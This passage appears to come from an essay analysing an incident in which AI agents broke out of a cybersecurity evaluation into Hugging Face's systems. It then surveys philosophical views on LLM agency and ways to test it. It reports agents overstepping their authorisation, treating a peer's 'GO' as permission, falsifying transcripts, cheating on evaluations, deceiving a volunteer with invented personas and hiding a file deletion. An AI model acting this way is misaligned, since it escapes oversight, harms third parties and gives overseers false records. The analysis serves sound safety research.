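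This representation also affected many of the agents' choices. Agents that had seen a calculated flag called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to find where it first appeared. They warned newcomers not to look at their flags. They tried to protect clean transcripts and recruited agents with spoiled ones for dangerous experiments. All of this behaviour makes sense if the check exists, and very little of it does otherwise. Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use requires this kind of connection between a belief and what a system does, but nobody altered a state inside the network to see whether the behaviour changed. Much of the belief was also stored outside the network, in messages that one agent wrote and hundreds read.

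The agents had good grounds for their mistake. Their instructions said that they would fail if they used any other approach, and some had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a check on how a model obtained its flag. They could also give up a belief when evidence contradicted it. When their sandboxes began to reset without warning, an early theory was that memory was running short. Other agents reported resets with memory to spare, and the theory lost support.

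The philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that describing the agents by their goal gives researchers a counterfactual to test. If the agents wanted a passing score, they would have stopped once they learned that the flag they already had was enough for the scorer, since they would have had no reason to go on. Agents acting out the part of a hacker would not have had that reason to stop, because the break-in is the interesting part of the story.

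Nobody has run this experiment on the research model, which OpenAI has since quarantined, but two episodes come close. In the first, an agent had invented a device that would report on the scorer after the agent's run ended. Near its deadline, the agent estimated that the calculated flag was more than 90% likely to be right and that the device carried a real risk of failure. It removed the device and submitted the flag. In the second, the board's main organiser had hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the ExploitGym programs. It seems to have lost interest in the attack when the agents it sent to look found no connection.

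Both agents abandoned a method when it stopped serving their goal, as Millière's argument predicts. But neither episode tests the argument well, because the first agent was about to finish anyway and neither agent learned that the check did not exist. Other agents might have carried on even if they had known this. OpenAI describes some that no longer reasoned about their own tasks and were collecting access and login details because these might be useful to the group.

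### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Most evidence about the agents' motives comes from their chains of thought. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems label the reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. According to the labels, 97 agents wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 were looking for solutions or for records of other attempts, and 66 wanted login details or infrastructure that the group could share. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping the others. When the AI systems had to pick one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

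A chain of thought is text that a model produces, and a model can produce a reason without acting on it. People, too, give sincere explanations of their behaviour that turn out to be wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that models frequently cheated without any reasoning about the cheating in their chains of thought. When asked about the cheating later, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some also considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead with it.

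Given these results, a chain of thought that mentions no bad motive is only weak evidence that the agent had none. The agent may have had a bad motive it didn't write down, or no motive that anyone could put into words. The results cast less doubt on the July transcripts, where the agents' stated reasons match their conduct. Agents wrote that the scorer would inspect their records, and then spent days on those records. They also put great effort into making their actions look innocent and, as far as the investigators could find, none into falsifying their reasoning. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were logged at all. So the agents probably didn't write their reasoning for the benefit of the scorer they imagined.

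Contraptions' *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, an AI-assisted essay, suggests a way to test whether such text affects what an agent does. The test is to change the agent's narration, keep everything else as nearly the same as possible, and see whether the agent then opens different files or uses different tools. If replacing a paragraph of reasoning with "working on it" makes no difference to what follows, the paragraph wasn't guiding what the agent did. Reasoning that passes the test could still be false, since the agents acted on a theory of the scorer that was wrong.

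The excited tone of the transcripts needs more cautious interpretation than the reasoning about the scorer. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the board. This shows that the model represented the discovery the way people write about exciting discoveries, but the agent's later conduct does not depend on whether it felt anything.

### What six days could establish

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the range of dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

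OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only thirty passages of raw reasoning to be quoted, so the report paraphrases many of the agents' words. The investigators say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. They also admit that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their findings.

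The agents had tampered with some of the evidence. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, record actions or results that were not what they appeared to be. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but more careful falsification would have been harder to spot. Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity.

The investigation's biggest weakness is that people read only a small part of the material. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages, with errors that nobody noticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues worry that this made the attackers look more impressive and better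 coordinated than they were, and could not rule out that the analysis agents had misled them on purpose.

The table of motives is the least reliable finding, because AI produced the labels and the investigators had no time to check them carefully. The count of messages comes from the board itself. The false belief about the scorer is better supported than either the motives or the stories of sacrifice. It appears in the agents' own posts and explains several separate projects, and OpenAI, which knows how its scorer works, confirms that the belief was false. However, OpenAI's account is not fully independent, because it drew partly on this investigation.

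### A goal, a story or a faulty product

The most obvious interpretation is that the agents' goal was a passing score. This explains their persistence, the range of methods they tried and the days they spent on an imaginary obstacle, but it explains less well why they helped one another so freely. One can always fix the explanation by adding a second goal, such as the group's success, and then a third for the agents that explored out of what looks like curiosity. The roughly 1,300 transcripts will contain a quotation to support almost any goal, so the interpretation needs to be tested with predictions like Millière's.

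It also fits poorly with the behaviour of one agent that was going to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. The agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" the first agent wrote, and carried on. The second agent had no power to authorise anything, and its message did not address the first agent's objection.

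Shalizi and Farrell, who see agents as storybooks that act themselves out, say that the message switched this one to a different storyline. In a thriller, an operation waits for the signal and then proceeds. This reading also fits the agents' vocabulary, since they called themselves a "swarm" and asked volunteers to accept "permadeath", a word from video games. Contraptions makes a similar case about the scorer. It compares the agents to James Thurber's Walter Mitty, who needs only to drive past a hospital to imagine himself a great surgeon, because they built an elaborate world of poisoned records on a thin cue. But the agents' instructions had told them that other methods would fail, which is a stronger cue than the comparison suggests.

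Another, more mundane explanation for "GO" is that the agents mistook messages on the board for instructions, which the investigators say may have happened. One researcher noted that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain the mistake. The agents could have made this mistake without playing a part, just as a new employee can misunderstand who is in charge and follow an order from someone with no right to give it.

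The story reading does not explain the agents' success well. A fictional hacker's code works because the author says so, but the agents' code had to work on Hugging Face's servers, and when it failed they tried other things until something worked. Shalizi and Farrell allow for this, because in their account the results of each command become part of the story. But a story that keeps changing after each failure until the agent has what it was after is hard to tell apart from the pursuit of a goal. The reading also does not explain why most of the agents joined the attack and a few refused, when they ran on the same model and read the same board, since either choice would make a good story.

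Other critics think that asking what the agents were doing distracts from what OpenAI did. In Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, Eryk Salvaggio points out that OpenAI switched off the models' safeguards, gave them impossible tasks with no way to quit, and left them a route to the internet. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues that the word "rogue" implies that an agent independently decided to do something prohibited, and lets companies escape responsibility. In AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, makes the same complaint about talk of autonomy and intent. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, says in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into HuggingFace* that any failure lay with the people who built the test, relaxed the controls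 and underestimated the model.

OpenAI's account supports much of this. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission and using a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists missed signals like this as the company's failure. OpenAI had software for monitoring chains of thought but did not run it on these tests. It says the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

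The product-failure reading is the best of the three at explaining why the attack was possible and why it went on so long. It explains much less about why the agents did what they did. An open route to the internet doesn't explain why they carried on for days when they already had the flag, or why they took such an interest in a scorer. Some of the supporting claims also go too far. Some agents refused on ethical grounds, which shows that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards but not removed them all. Higgins writes mainly about later incidents, in which OpenAI's agents got into government databases during routine research, and sees no sign that anyone had restricted those agents. But the ExploitGym agents did have limits. Their instructions named the one weakness they were allowed to use, and one of them wrote that the user had authorised only the target server.

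Salvaggio is right, however, about how to interpret the numbers. Nearly all of the "1,200 agents" were the same model, run over and over. When more than 90% of the agents then active on the board joined the attack, it was closer to one person answering the same question hundreds of times than to hundreds of independent judgements in favour of the attack.

The product-failure reading is mostly about who is responsible, and it can be true together with either of the other readings. If a man leaves his gate open and his dog bites the postman, the man is responsible even if the dog chose to bite.

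### From 0.8% to 62.8%

The Hugging Face attack was the largest incident of the year, but there were others. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running on both companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online during British government tests. In the worst case, which Techdirt describes, an agent invented several people to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. When someone challenged the agent, it rewrote its earlier posts to look harmless. In one of AISI's own tests, which a mistake had made impossible to solve, a model tried so persistently to access the institute's evaluation system that it set off a security alert.

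Incidents like these are weak evidence of how often models misbehave, because people hear about them only when something goes wrong. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The table adds results for Claude Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

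| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All the models faced the same scenarios, so the scenarios alone can't explain a range this wide. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable models available and cheated least, so cheating doesn't simply increase with ability. AISI also found no clear relationship between cheating and capability in its cybersecurity tests, and concluded that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model. Three Google models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the cause must be more specific than which company made them.

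Finished models differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which part of training matters. Evidence from within a single training run is more direct. OpenAI reviewed a run that had contributed to its research model and found that elaborate cheating had become more common as the run went on, and that the training had rewarded it. Unauthorised messages between agents had also increased. According to InternetUA, Anthropic reported in August that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

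The same model cheats more or less depending on its instructions, so training is not the whole cause. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks with three different prompts. With no instruction about cheating, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs. When the prompt listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%, although four models cheated more after being told not to. OpenAI found that its usual ChatGPT harness and system prompt could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. A cheating rate therefore describes a model together with its prompt and harness, on a particular kind of task.

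This evidence doesn't settle whether the models were pursuing a goal or continuing a story. Training that rewards cheating could teach a model to want high scores by any means, or it could make cheating the usual next step in a transcript about a difficult test. Training against cheating could weaken that desire, strengthen a prohibition or change the usual next step. A low rate of cheating is not evidence that a model lacks goals, just as an accountant's honesty is not evidence that he has no interest in money. A low rate also gives little protection when there are many runs. If GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% rate carried over to a test with 10,000 runs, about 80 of them would involve cheating, and in July one agent was enough to start the board that the others found.

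## Must an agent have goals that come from itself?

OpenAI told the agents on the message board to pass a test, and they tried breaking into Hugging Face as a step towards that, though nobody had told them to. Some philosophers would say that the break-in was still part of OpenAI's project, because it served OpenAI's goal. In their view, an LLM system can't be an agent until it has goals of its own, however clever its steps are.

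People who say an agent's goals must come from itself mean different things by that. A goal could be a system's own because nobody else set it, because the system has something to lose, because it formed the goal from its own experience, or because it is committed to the goal as a person is to a promise.

### Borrowed goals

The philosopher Tom Cochrane gives the simplest version of the argument in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026). A thermostat regulates the temperature without having the goal of regulating it. A book's words refer to things, but the book has no goal of referring to them. The goals belong to the people who use these objects. Cochrane says we should be convinced that a computer program's goals don't depend on a human's before we credit it with agency.

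He accepts that AI agents develop complicated and unexpected sub-goals, but he thinks these mean nothing apart from the aims that humans set. A footballer runs past a defender to score, but without a game of football, scoring is only making a ball cross a line. By the same reasoning, the July agents' search for login details had no meaning apart from OpenAI's wish to run a test.

The football example shows that a sub-goal needs a larger goal, but not that the larger goal has to start with the player. A child whose parents chose the sport, club and position is still trying to get past the defender.

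Human goals also come from outside the people who have them. Natural selection made us hungry, and parents and teachers gave us many of our other wants. If an outside origin disqualified a goal, no human would have any goals of their own. List similarly points out that a judge who holds someone responsible for a crime doesn't require them to have controlled the whole process that formed their character, because nobody has that control.

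Cochrane could answer that evolution has no aims, so nobody intended animals to feel hunger, whereas a user does intend a model to produce a diagram. But then agency would depend on whether somebody intended the goal, which gives an odd result for border collies. Shepherds bred them to want to round up sheep because that suited the shepherds, yet a collie cutting off a stray ewe is clearly an agent.

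Employees raise the same difficulty. An accountant who fills in a stranger's tax return is working towards a goal that is entirely the stranger's. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) points out that law and economics define an agent as "a person employed to do or act on behalf of another". In that sense, a person is an agent because they serve someone else's purpose.

A defender of Cochrane can reasonably reply that the accountant took the job for reasons of her own, such as paying the rent. Her goals trace back to something she wants for herself, whereas the README system's goals trace back to the user. The collie also gets hungry and tired, and probably enjoys the chase.

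This reply gives up the claim about where goals come from. On this view, the accountant and the collie differ from the README system because they care about something, wherever the caring came from. Cochrane himself writes that a genuine agent has goals in order to promote things it cares about, and he thinks AI systems are unlikely to care independently because caring grows out of the constant work of staying alive. So the argument depends much less on who set the goal than on whether something has to be alive to care.

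### What a bacterium has at stake

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, make the most detailed case that LLMs lack what living things have. They first concede that if thinking consists of drawing inferences from internal representations of the world, as computational theories of the mind hold, it is hard to deny that LLMs are agents. For example, a model that reads the forecast and recommends an umbrella has drawn the same inference as a person who reads it and takes one.

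They reject such theories as too generous. Reaching for a bicycle is an action, but being blown into one by the wind is not, and they want a definition that explains the difference. The one they use comes from a 2009 paper by Barandiaran and other colleagues, and it has three conditions:

1. *Individuality.* An agent produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so marks itself off from its surroundings.
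2. *Normativity.* Because it can fail to sustain itself, some things are good for it and others bad.
3. *Interactional asymmetry.* It adjusts its dealings with its surroundings to meet those standards, so that it, more than the surroundings, is the source of what happens.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It builds itself, which makes sugar good for it and poison bad, and it changes its own movement to reach more sugar. A hospital patient doesn't meet the third condition while a nurse is looking after him, because the care is good for him but he isn't the one providing it.

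Barandiaran and Almendros think LLMs clearly fail the first condition. People build them and keep them running, and the hardware works the same way whatever it is computing. It is hard even to say what the individual would be. An LLM's activity also doesn't change its weights.

According to Barandiaran and Almendros, LLMs fail the second condition because nothing bad happens to a model that does badly. Its standards come from a loss function, the formula engineers use to measure its errors during training. As a symptom of this, they point out that LLMs can often find the mistake in an answer if asked to look for it, but otherwise never "realize" that they have made one.

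Barandiaran and Almendros think LLMs fail the third condition, which concerns initiative, only partly. A bare LLM waits for a prompt and then produces an answer. In an agent system, the output becomes part of the next input, so the model partly shapes what it responds to. They compare the bare model to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Memory files, plans and tools give a model more initiative, but they don't give it a self to maintain or anything to lose. The two philosophers conclude that an LLM is an automaton, a "library-that-talks", which performs operations rather than actions.

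The symptom is the easiest part of this to check, and it no longer fits the evidence. The July agents dropped their mistaken theory about the sandbox resets, although no user had asked them to look for mistakes. Barandiaran and Almendros could correctly reply that an agent can detect a failure without minding it. The second condition would then rest entirely on the claim that only something that can perish has standards of its own.

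That claim is hard to keep in its simple form because people run into burning houses and die for causes. Barandiaran and Almendros answer that a person is also a web of habits that keeps itself going through action. They say they want to get the sentences of their paper right because they see themselves as philosophers and are sustaining that identity.

This account explains why anyone writes philosophy much better than one based on hunger does. It also weakens the case against machines, because it doesn't require an agent to have a metabolism. A program could have dispositions that last because it acts on them. Reinforcement learning already works somewhat like this, since what a model does in training affects which of its dispositions survive. Engineers still decide what counts as success, and the process usually stops before customers get the model, although a company could choose to continue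 it after release.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection to the definition. They argue that each property in the 2009 paper depends on a frame of reference that somebody has to choose. For example, Codex doesn't repair its own servers, but OpenAI pays people to keep them running, so if we draw the boundary around the company, its staff and its software, the whole system maintains itself fairly well. Living things depend on outsiders too. A tapeworm has no gut and relies on its host to digest its food. The best reply to the objection is probably that a tapeworm builds its own skin, so its boundary doesn't depend on an observer's choice the way the boundary around a company's software does.

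### Agentic and agentive

The AI researchers Xing, Deng and Hou (2026) look for agency inside the system without asking whether it is alive. In *Critique of Agent Model*, they call a system *agentic* if its competence comes from workflows that engineers built around it, and *agentive* if its competence comes from its own internal organisation. They apply the distinction to goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning.

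By this standard, the README system is mostly agentic. Its goal is in the prompt, its memory is in the harness's transcript, and the model has learned nothing when the job ends. The main exception is decision-making, because the model selects each command.

Xing and colleagues also propose a design for an agentive system that would break its own goals into parts, simulate the results of its actions before taking them and keep learning. They say this learning should be "continuous and endogenous" (quoted in Downes, 2026), drawing on both the system's experience in use and attempts it only imagines. They expect such a system to remain under human oversight. Deng sums up the aim in a comment on the paper, saying that better agents will come from "models that can harness themselves".

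Who made the plan and who can change it matter more than where the parts are. Location can't matter much, because the system would behave exactly as before if an engineer packed the harness and the weights into a single file, and people don't lose their agency by keeping their plans in a diary. The July agents kept their plans, tools and rules on a message board outside the network, which seems agentic, but no engineer had designed the board or written anything on it. The two categories have no obvious place for a system that builds its own scaffolding.

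### Goals that grow out of experience

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, take a position between the sceptics and the defenders. In their view, a system's first goals can come from any source, whether a programmer or, metaphorically, mother nature. The system is an agent if it goes on to form further goals from its own particular history.

In their model, three things influence an agent's actions and the goals it forms: its accessible history (what it has learned and achieved so far), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can act, which it can add to) and its environment. Its actions and goals then change all three. A capuchin monkey that has learned from its peers to get food by cracking things open with a stone may begin trying to crack open any object it finds. Its goal of eating is innate, but this new goal comes from its own experience.

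Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil don't count single-celled organisms as agents in this sense, because the way such an organism reacts to light seems to depend on its species, not its history. So the bacterium, which is the model agent for Barandiaran and Almendros, doesn't meet this standard, though an LLM system might one day.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil try the model on two systems from 2023. One is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents run on ChatGPT. Each resident starts with a one-paragraph description and keeps a record of what it sees and does, which it uses to plan its day. Smallville's makers prompted one character, Isabella, to organise a Valentine's party. Isabella invited nine others, three of them invited more, and those that accepted changed their plans. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think one could call these characters genuine agents inside the simulation. Smallville's makers make a more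 modest comparison, to animated Disney characters.

The other system, Coscientist, uses GPT-4 to plan chemical reactions and run them in a real laboratory. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil classify it as a tool because its four modules are fixed and it returns to its starting state after each experiment. An artificial agent would need something like Smallville's memory together with Coscientist's access to the world.

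By these standards, the July agents come close. They built new tools, and what an agent took on depended on its past. For example, organisers sought volunteers for dangerous experiments among agents that had already spoiled their chances. But the agents lacked a long history. Each run lasted days at most, and a fresh copy would have started with none of that history except what it could read on the board.

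The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini are more willing to call such systems agents. They argue that language agents built like the residents of Smallville may already have beliefs and desires, because their stored records and plans function as beliefs and desires do in people. A character goes to the party because its records include the time of the party and its plan is to attend. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) is more cautious, treating language agents and reinforcement learning as plausible routes by which AI systems might soon acquire robust agency.

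The LLM reads the record of when the party is, combines it with other information and acts on the result. A sceptic may point out that a wall calendar also records the date, but the calendar does nothing by itself. Whether this difference is enough depends partly on how consistently the LLM does these things. Smallville's characters sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or embellished what they knew.

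### Can training give a system goals?

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects the idea that rewards could give a model real goals. It says that reinforcement learning from human feedback teaches a model to behave as if it had preferences, but "merely adjusts statistical tendencies". That is true, but training a dog also merely adjusts the connections between its neurons, and we can't tell from a description of the mechanism whether the result is a goal.

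In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) gives a reason to think that some kinds of training do produce goals. He compares two programs. AlexNet learned to label photographs. Its training supplied the correct label for each photograph and adjusted the network towards it, and AlexNet's answers had no effect on which photograph came next. DQN learned to play Atari games. It received the picture on the screen and any change in the score, but was never told which move was right. Its moves also determined what it saw next, so a move that scored nothing might be the only way to reach a position worth thousands of points.

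To learn this, DQN has to pass credit back from a reward to the moves that led to it. After taking action *a* in situation *s*, it calculates an error:

error = R + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the program's current estimate of the total reward that will follow from the action. R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, and a′ is the action that looks best there. The number γ makes later rewards count for less. The program then moves its estimate in the direction of the error.

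Suppose a job has two steps, where opening a file earns nothing and editing it earns 1 point. Every estimate starts at zero, γ is 0.9, and the program corrects half of each error. On the first attempt, opening the file leaves every estimate at zero, but editing it produces an error of 1, so the estimate for editing rises to 0.5. On the second attempt, opening the file produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so the estimate for opening rises to 0.225. The program now favours opening the file, although nobody has rewarded it for doing so.

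For Butlin, a system is an agent if it learned to produce its outputs because of what they lead to. A program that learned only to copy DQN's recorded moves could play just as well but would not be an agent, because its training checked only whether its moves matched the record, not what they led to. A system that did learn from consequences remains an agent after its developers freeze its weights.

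Base models aren't agents on this account, because during pre-training a model's guess doesn't affect the text that comes next. Post-training can change that, since a model trained on multi-step tasks receives the results of its own commands and a score for the outcome. As Barandiaran and Almendros describe it, the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 compares whole chains of thought instead of using the formula above, but Butlin also accepts methods that credit each action with the total reward that followed it. So today's agent systems probably meet his definition. His definition is minimal, and he says it isn't meant to describe what happens when a person has a goal in mind.

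Butlin's account also casts doubt on the claim that humans set the goals that ultimately drive an AI agent. OpenAI's training had unintentionally rewarded cheating, and the July agents spent days on methods that their instructions ruled out. If their goal was to get a passing score by any means, neither the user nor the developer endorsed it. One could say that OpenAI set this goal by accident, but parents also give their children many goals by accident.

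*AI Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments* describes an informal experiment in which changkun repeatedly gave agents a clean computer and no task, and let them decide what to do. Claude always made Conway's Game of Life, a simulation of cells living and dying on a grid. Codex always made a to-do app. Both are very common programming exercises, so the agents may just have produced the most likely project. We would also expect this repetition under van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's model, because fresh copies have no separate histories from which to develop different goals.

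### Standing behind what one does

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) applies a stricter standard and asks what an LLM would need to be morally responsible. He argues that responsibility requires an agent that commits itself to what it does. Someone who deceives a friend has committed herself to a course of action and can be asked to justify it, whereas someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure has not. In his view, an agent can commit itself only if it can take an action as its own and has thoughts that mean something to it.

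Keshet explains the last requirement by comparing a thought about a dog with a thermometer's reading. If I see a dog in the yard and think "there is a dog in the yard", my thought is about the dog for me, and if there is no dog, I am mistaken. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only for the people who read it, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned. Keshet thinks an LLM's words, like the thermometer's reading, get their meaning from us.

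Keshet's title refers to the random draw that picks each token. This draw lets a model answer the same question differently each time, which may look like choosing. He is right that it isn't, but the argument for LLM agency doesn't depend on the draw being a choice. A model set to always take the most probable token loses this variation but can still do most of what it could before.

His description of training is less convincing. He writes that sampling plays no part in it, but this is true only of pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own outputs and their consequences change the weights, which is the difference that matters to Butlin.

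Keshet also observes that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two. Within a single job, however, one of the July agents ran the risky experiment it had promised to run, after another agent insisted that it do so.

Keshet could say that this only resembled keeping a promise, because there was nobody there to whom the promise meant anything. He gives much the same answer to functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role. He says a system could have all the right workings and still not own what it does. But if no behaviour or internal mechanism would be enough, it is hard to see what evidence could count for or against his view.

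His practical conclusion, that designers, users and institutions remain responsible, doesn't need so much philosophy, since an LLM can't pay damages. The argument also doesn't rule out lesser kinds of agency, because toddlers and dogs do things on purpose without being morally responsible for them.

### Five scales instead of one line

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, rates systems on five dimensions and thinks it is a mistake to look for a single line between agents and non-agents. The dimensions are goal-directedness, autonomy (acting without being triggered by someone, and learning about the world), efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning, and intentionality, by which he means acting for reasons that one can reflect on.

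The original ChatGPT scores low on autonomy, because it does nothing until someone sends a prompt, and on efficacy, because it only gives text to a person, who then acts. A harness raises both scores without changing the network. A bacterium has some autonomy and efficacy but doesn't plan. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, has very little efficacy but scores high on everything else. Dung sees no need to say which of two such beings is more of an agent overall.

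Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil want to keep the distinction between agents and things that merely resemble them, because we treat the two differently. Once a cat has developed a liking for pushing things off tables, its owner stops leaving mugs there. But one might also move a mug off a wobbly table, which isn't an agent. They have a better point about trust. We rely on machines, but we trust people to understand why something is wrong, and someone deciding whether to remove a system's safeguards must make a yes-or-no decision. Still, that person would learn more from a rating of the system's planning or efficacy than from the word "agent".

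### When the user cancels the job

Suppose the user who asked for an architecture diagram writes halfway through, "Stop, we don't need it," and the system keeps drawing. Cochrane's test was whether a human has to want the goal, and now no human wants the diagram. When the user cancelled it, either the goal became the system's own or the system's steps lost their meaning.

Neither is plausible, because the cancellation might not change anything in the system. If the user had changed her mind without telling anyone, the system would have run the same commands in the same order. It would be strange if her change of mind alone had made it an agent.

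An agent's goal can begin with someone else, which counts against saying that the goal remains hers because it began with her. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese soldier, kept fighting in the Philippines until 1974, more than 28 years after Japan had surrendered. He didn't believe the war was over, and he gave up only when his former commander came to relieve him of duty. His goal began as an order, and his country had long since stopped wanting it carried out. He was an agent throughout, including the months when the order was still in force.

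Persistence doesn't prove agency either. A heater with a jammed switch keeps heating after someone turns the dial down. The system might carry on because the harness never passed on the message, or because a transcript full of drawing steps makes more drawing steps the most likely continuation. It would be stronger evidence of agency if the system had processed the message, lost its access to the file, and found another way to finish the diagram.

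*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) counts goal persistence as one dimension of agency and describes it as adapting strategies to keep pursuing a goal despite obstacles. A user's message to stop is an obstacle for a system that aims to finish a diagram, but it ends the task for a system that aims to do what the user wants. Stopping at once is therefore no evidence against agency, just as an accountant who stops work on a tax return when the client cancels is still an agent.

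Researchers could also look inside the network. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) searches for an internal state that represents a sub-goal while a model writes code. It cites a 1993 experiment by Goschke and Kuhl, who found that people recognise intentions they have yet to carry out more readily than completed ones. If an LLM has a state that marks a goal as pending, researchers could check whether that state fades when the user cancels the goal.

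The result would matter to Butlin and List, who care about what produces the behaviour, but not to Barandiaran and Almendros, because a system that persisted with its diagram to the end would still have nothing at stake.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Evidence could settle several of the smaller disputes, such as whether a system notices its own failures, whether copies with different histories develop different goals, and whether training taught a model to seek a result or only to produce the usual next step. A sceptic who says that LLMs never do these things could therefore be proved wrong.

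Experiments can't settle whether an agent has to be alive, because the dispute is over how to define agency. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that LLMs draw inferences, and defenders of LLM agency accept that LLMs don't metabolise. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) offers another definition, the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions, which deliberately includes artificial systems.

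Which definition to use depends on what someone wants to explain or decide. A biologist studying how purposes first appeared in nature has good reason to prefer a definition that includes bacteria and excludes Codex. An engineer deciding which passwords to give a system should care more about Butlin's distinction, because a system that has learned to act for results may find ways to get them that nobody specified, whether or not failure matters to it.

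The engineer would make a serious mistake by borrowing the biologist's answer and concluding that a system with no goals of its own must be safe to leave alone. Barandiaran and Almendros, who deny that LLMs are agents, warn against a similar inference. They object to critics who think the risks would mostly disappear if people stopped believing the hype and saw LLMs as simple statistical machines, because this view overlooks what the machines can do.

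## Which tests would separate agency from pattern completion?

An agent system can finish the README job, but it is an open question whether it acts in order to get the diagram made or only produces the steps that usually come next. A test can help answer this only if the two hypotheses predict different behaviour.

If we watch a man take the number 12 bus to his office every morning, we can't tell whether he takes it to reach the office or out of routine. Both explanations predict that he will be on the bus tomorrow. But if his office moves off the bus route and he still boards the number 12, he is probably acting out of routine.

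Most benchmarks hardly help to separate agency from pattern completion. Suppose a system guided by outcomes would pass a coding test 90% of the time, and a system that had only learned the usual steps would pass it 85% of the time. A pass is then 1.06 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second (0.90 / 0.85). This likelihood ratio is so close to 1 that a pass hardly helps to tell the two apart. Running the test a thousand times doesn't help much either, because nobody knows the two pass rates accurately enough to say which kind of system should score 85% and which 90%.

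Longer tasks are somewhat better tests because more can go wrong along the way, but a time horizon still measures only task completion. Altered problems, such as the question about the kiwis, can separate recall from a general procedure, but that doesn't establish agency. A pocket calculator applies a general procedure to new sums without trying to achieve anything.

### Rats that stop pressing

Animal psychologists have the same problem with rats. A rat that gets a food pellet for pressing a lever may press because it wants the pellet, or it may press out of habit, because past rewards have made being in the box enough to trigger pressing. The standard test is outcome devaluation, in which experimenters spoil the reward and see whether the rat still presses the lever.

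*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the procedure. First, a rat learns to press a lever for pellets. Then the experimenters give it pellets separately and inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill, so that it comes to dislike them. Finally, they let it press the lever again, now without producing pellets, and count the presses. If pressing still produced pellets, the rat could learn directly that pressing now brings something nasty. Without them, it has to combine two things it learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are bad.

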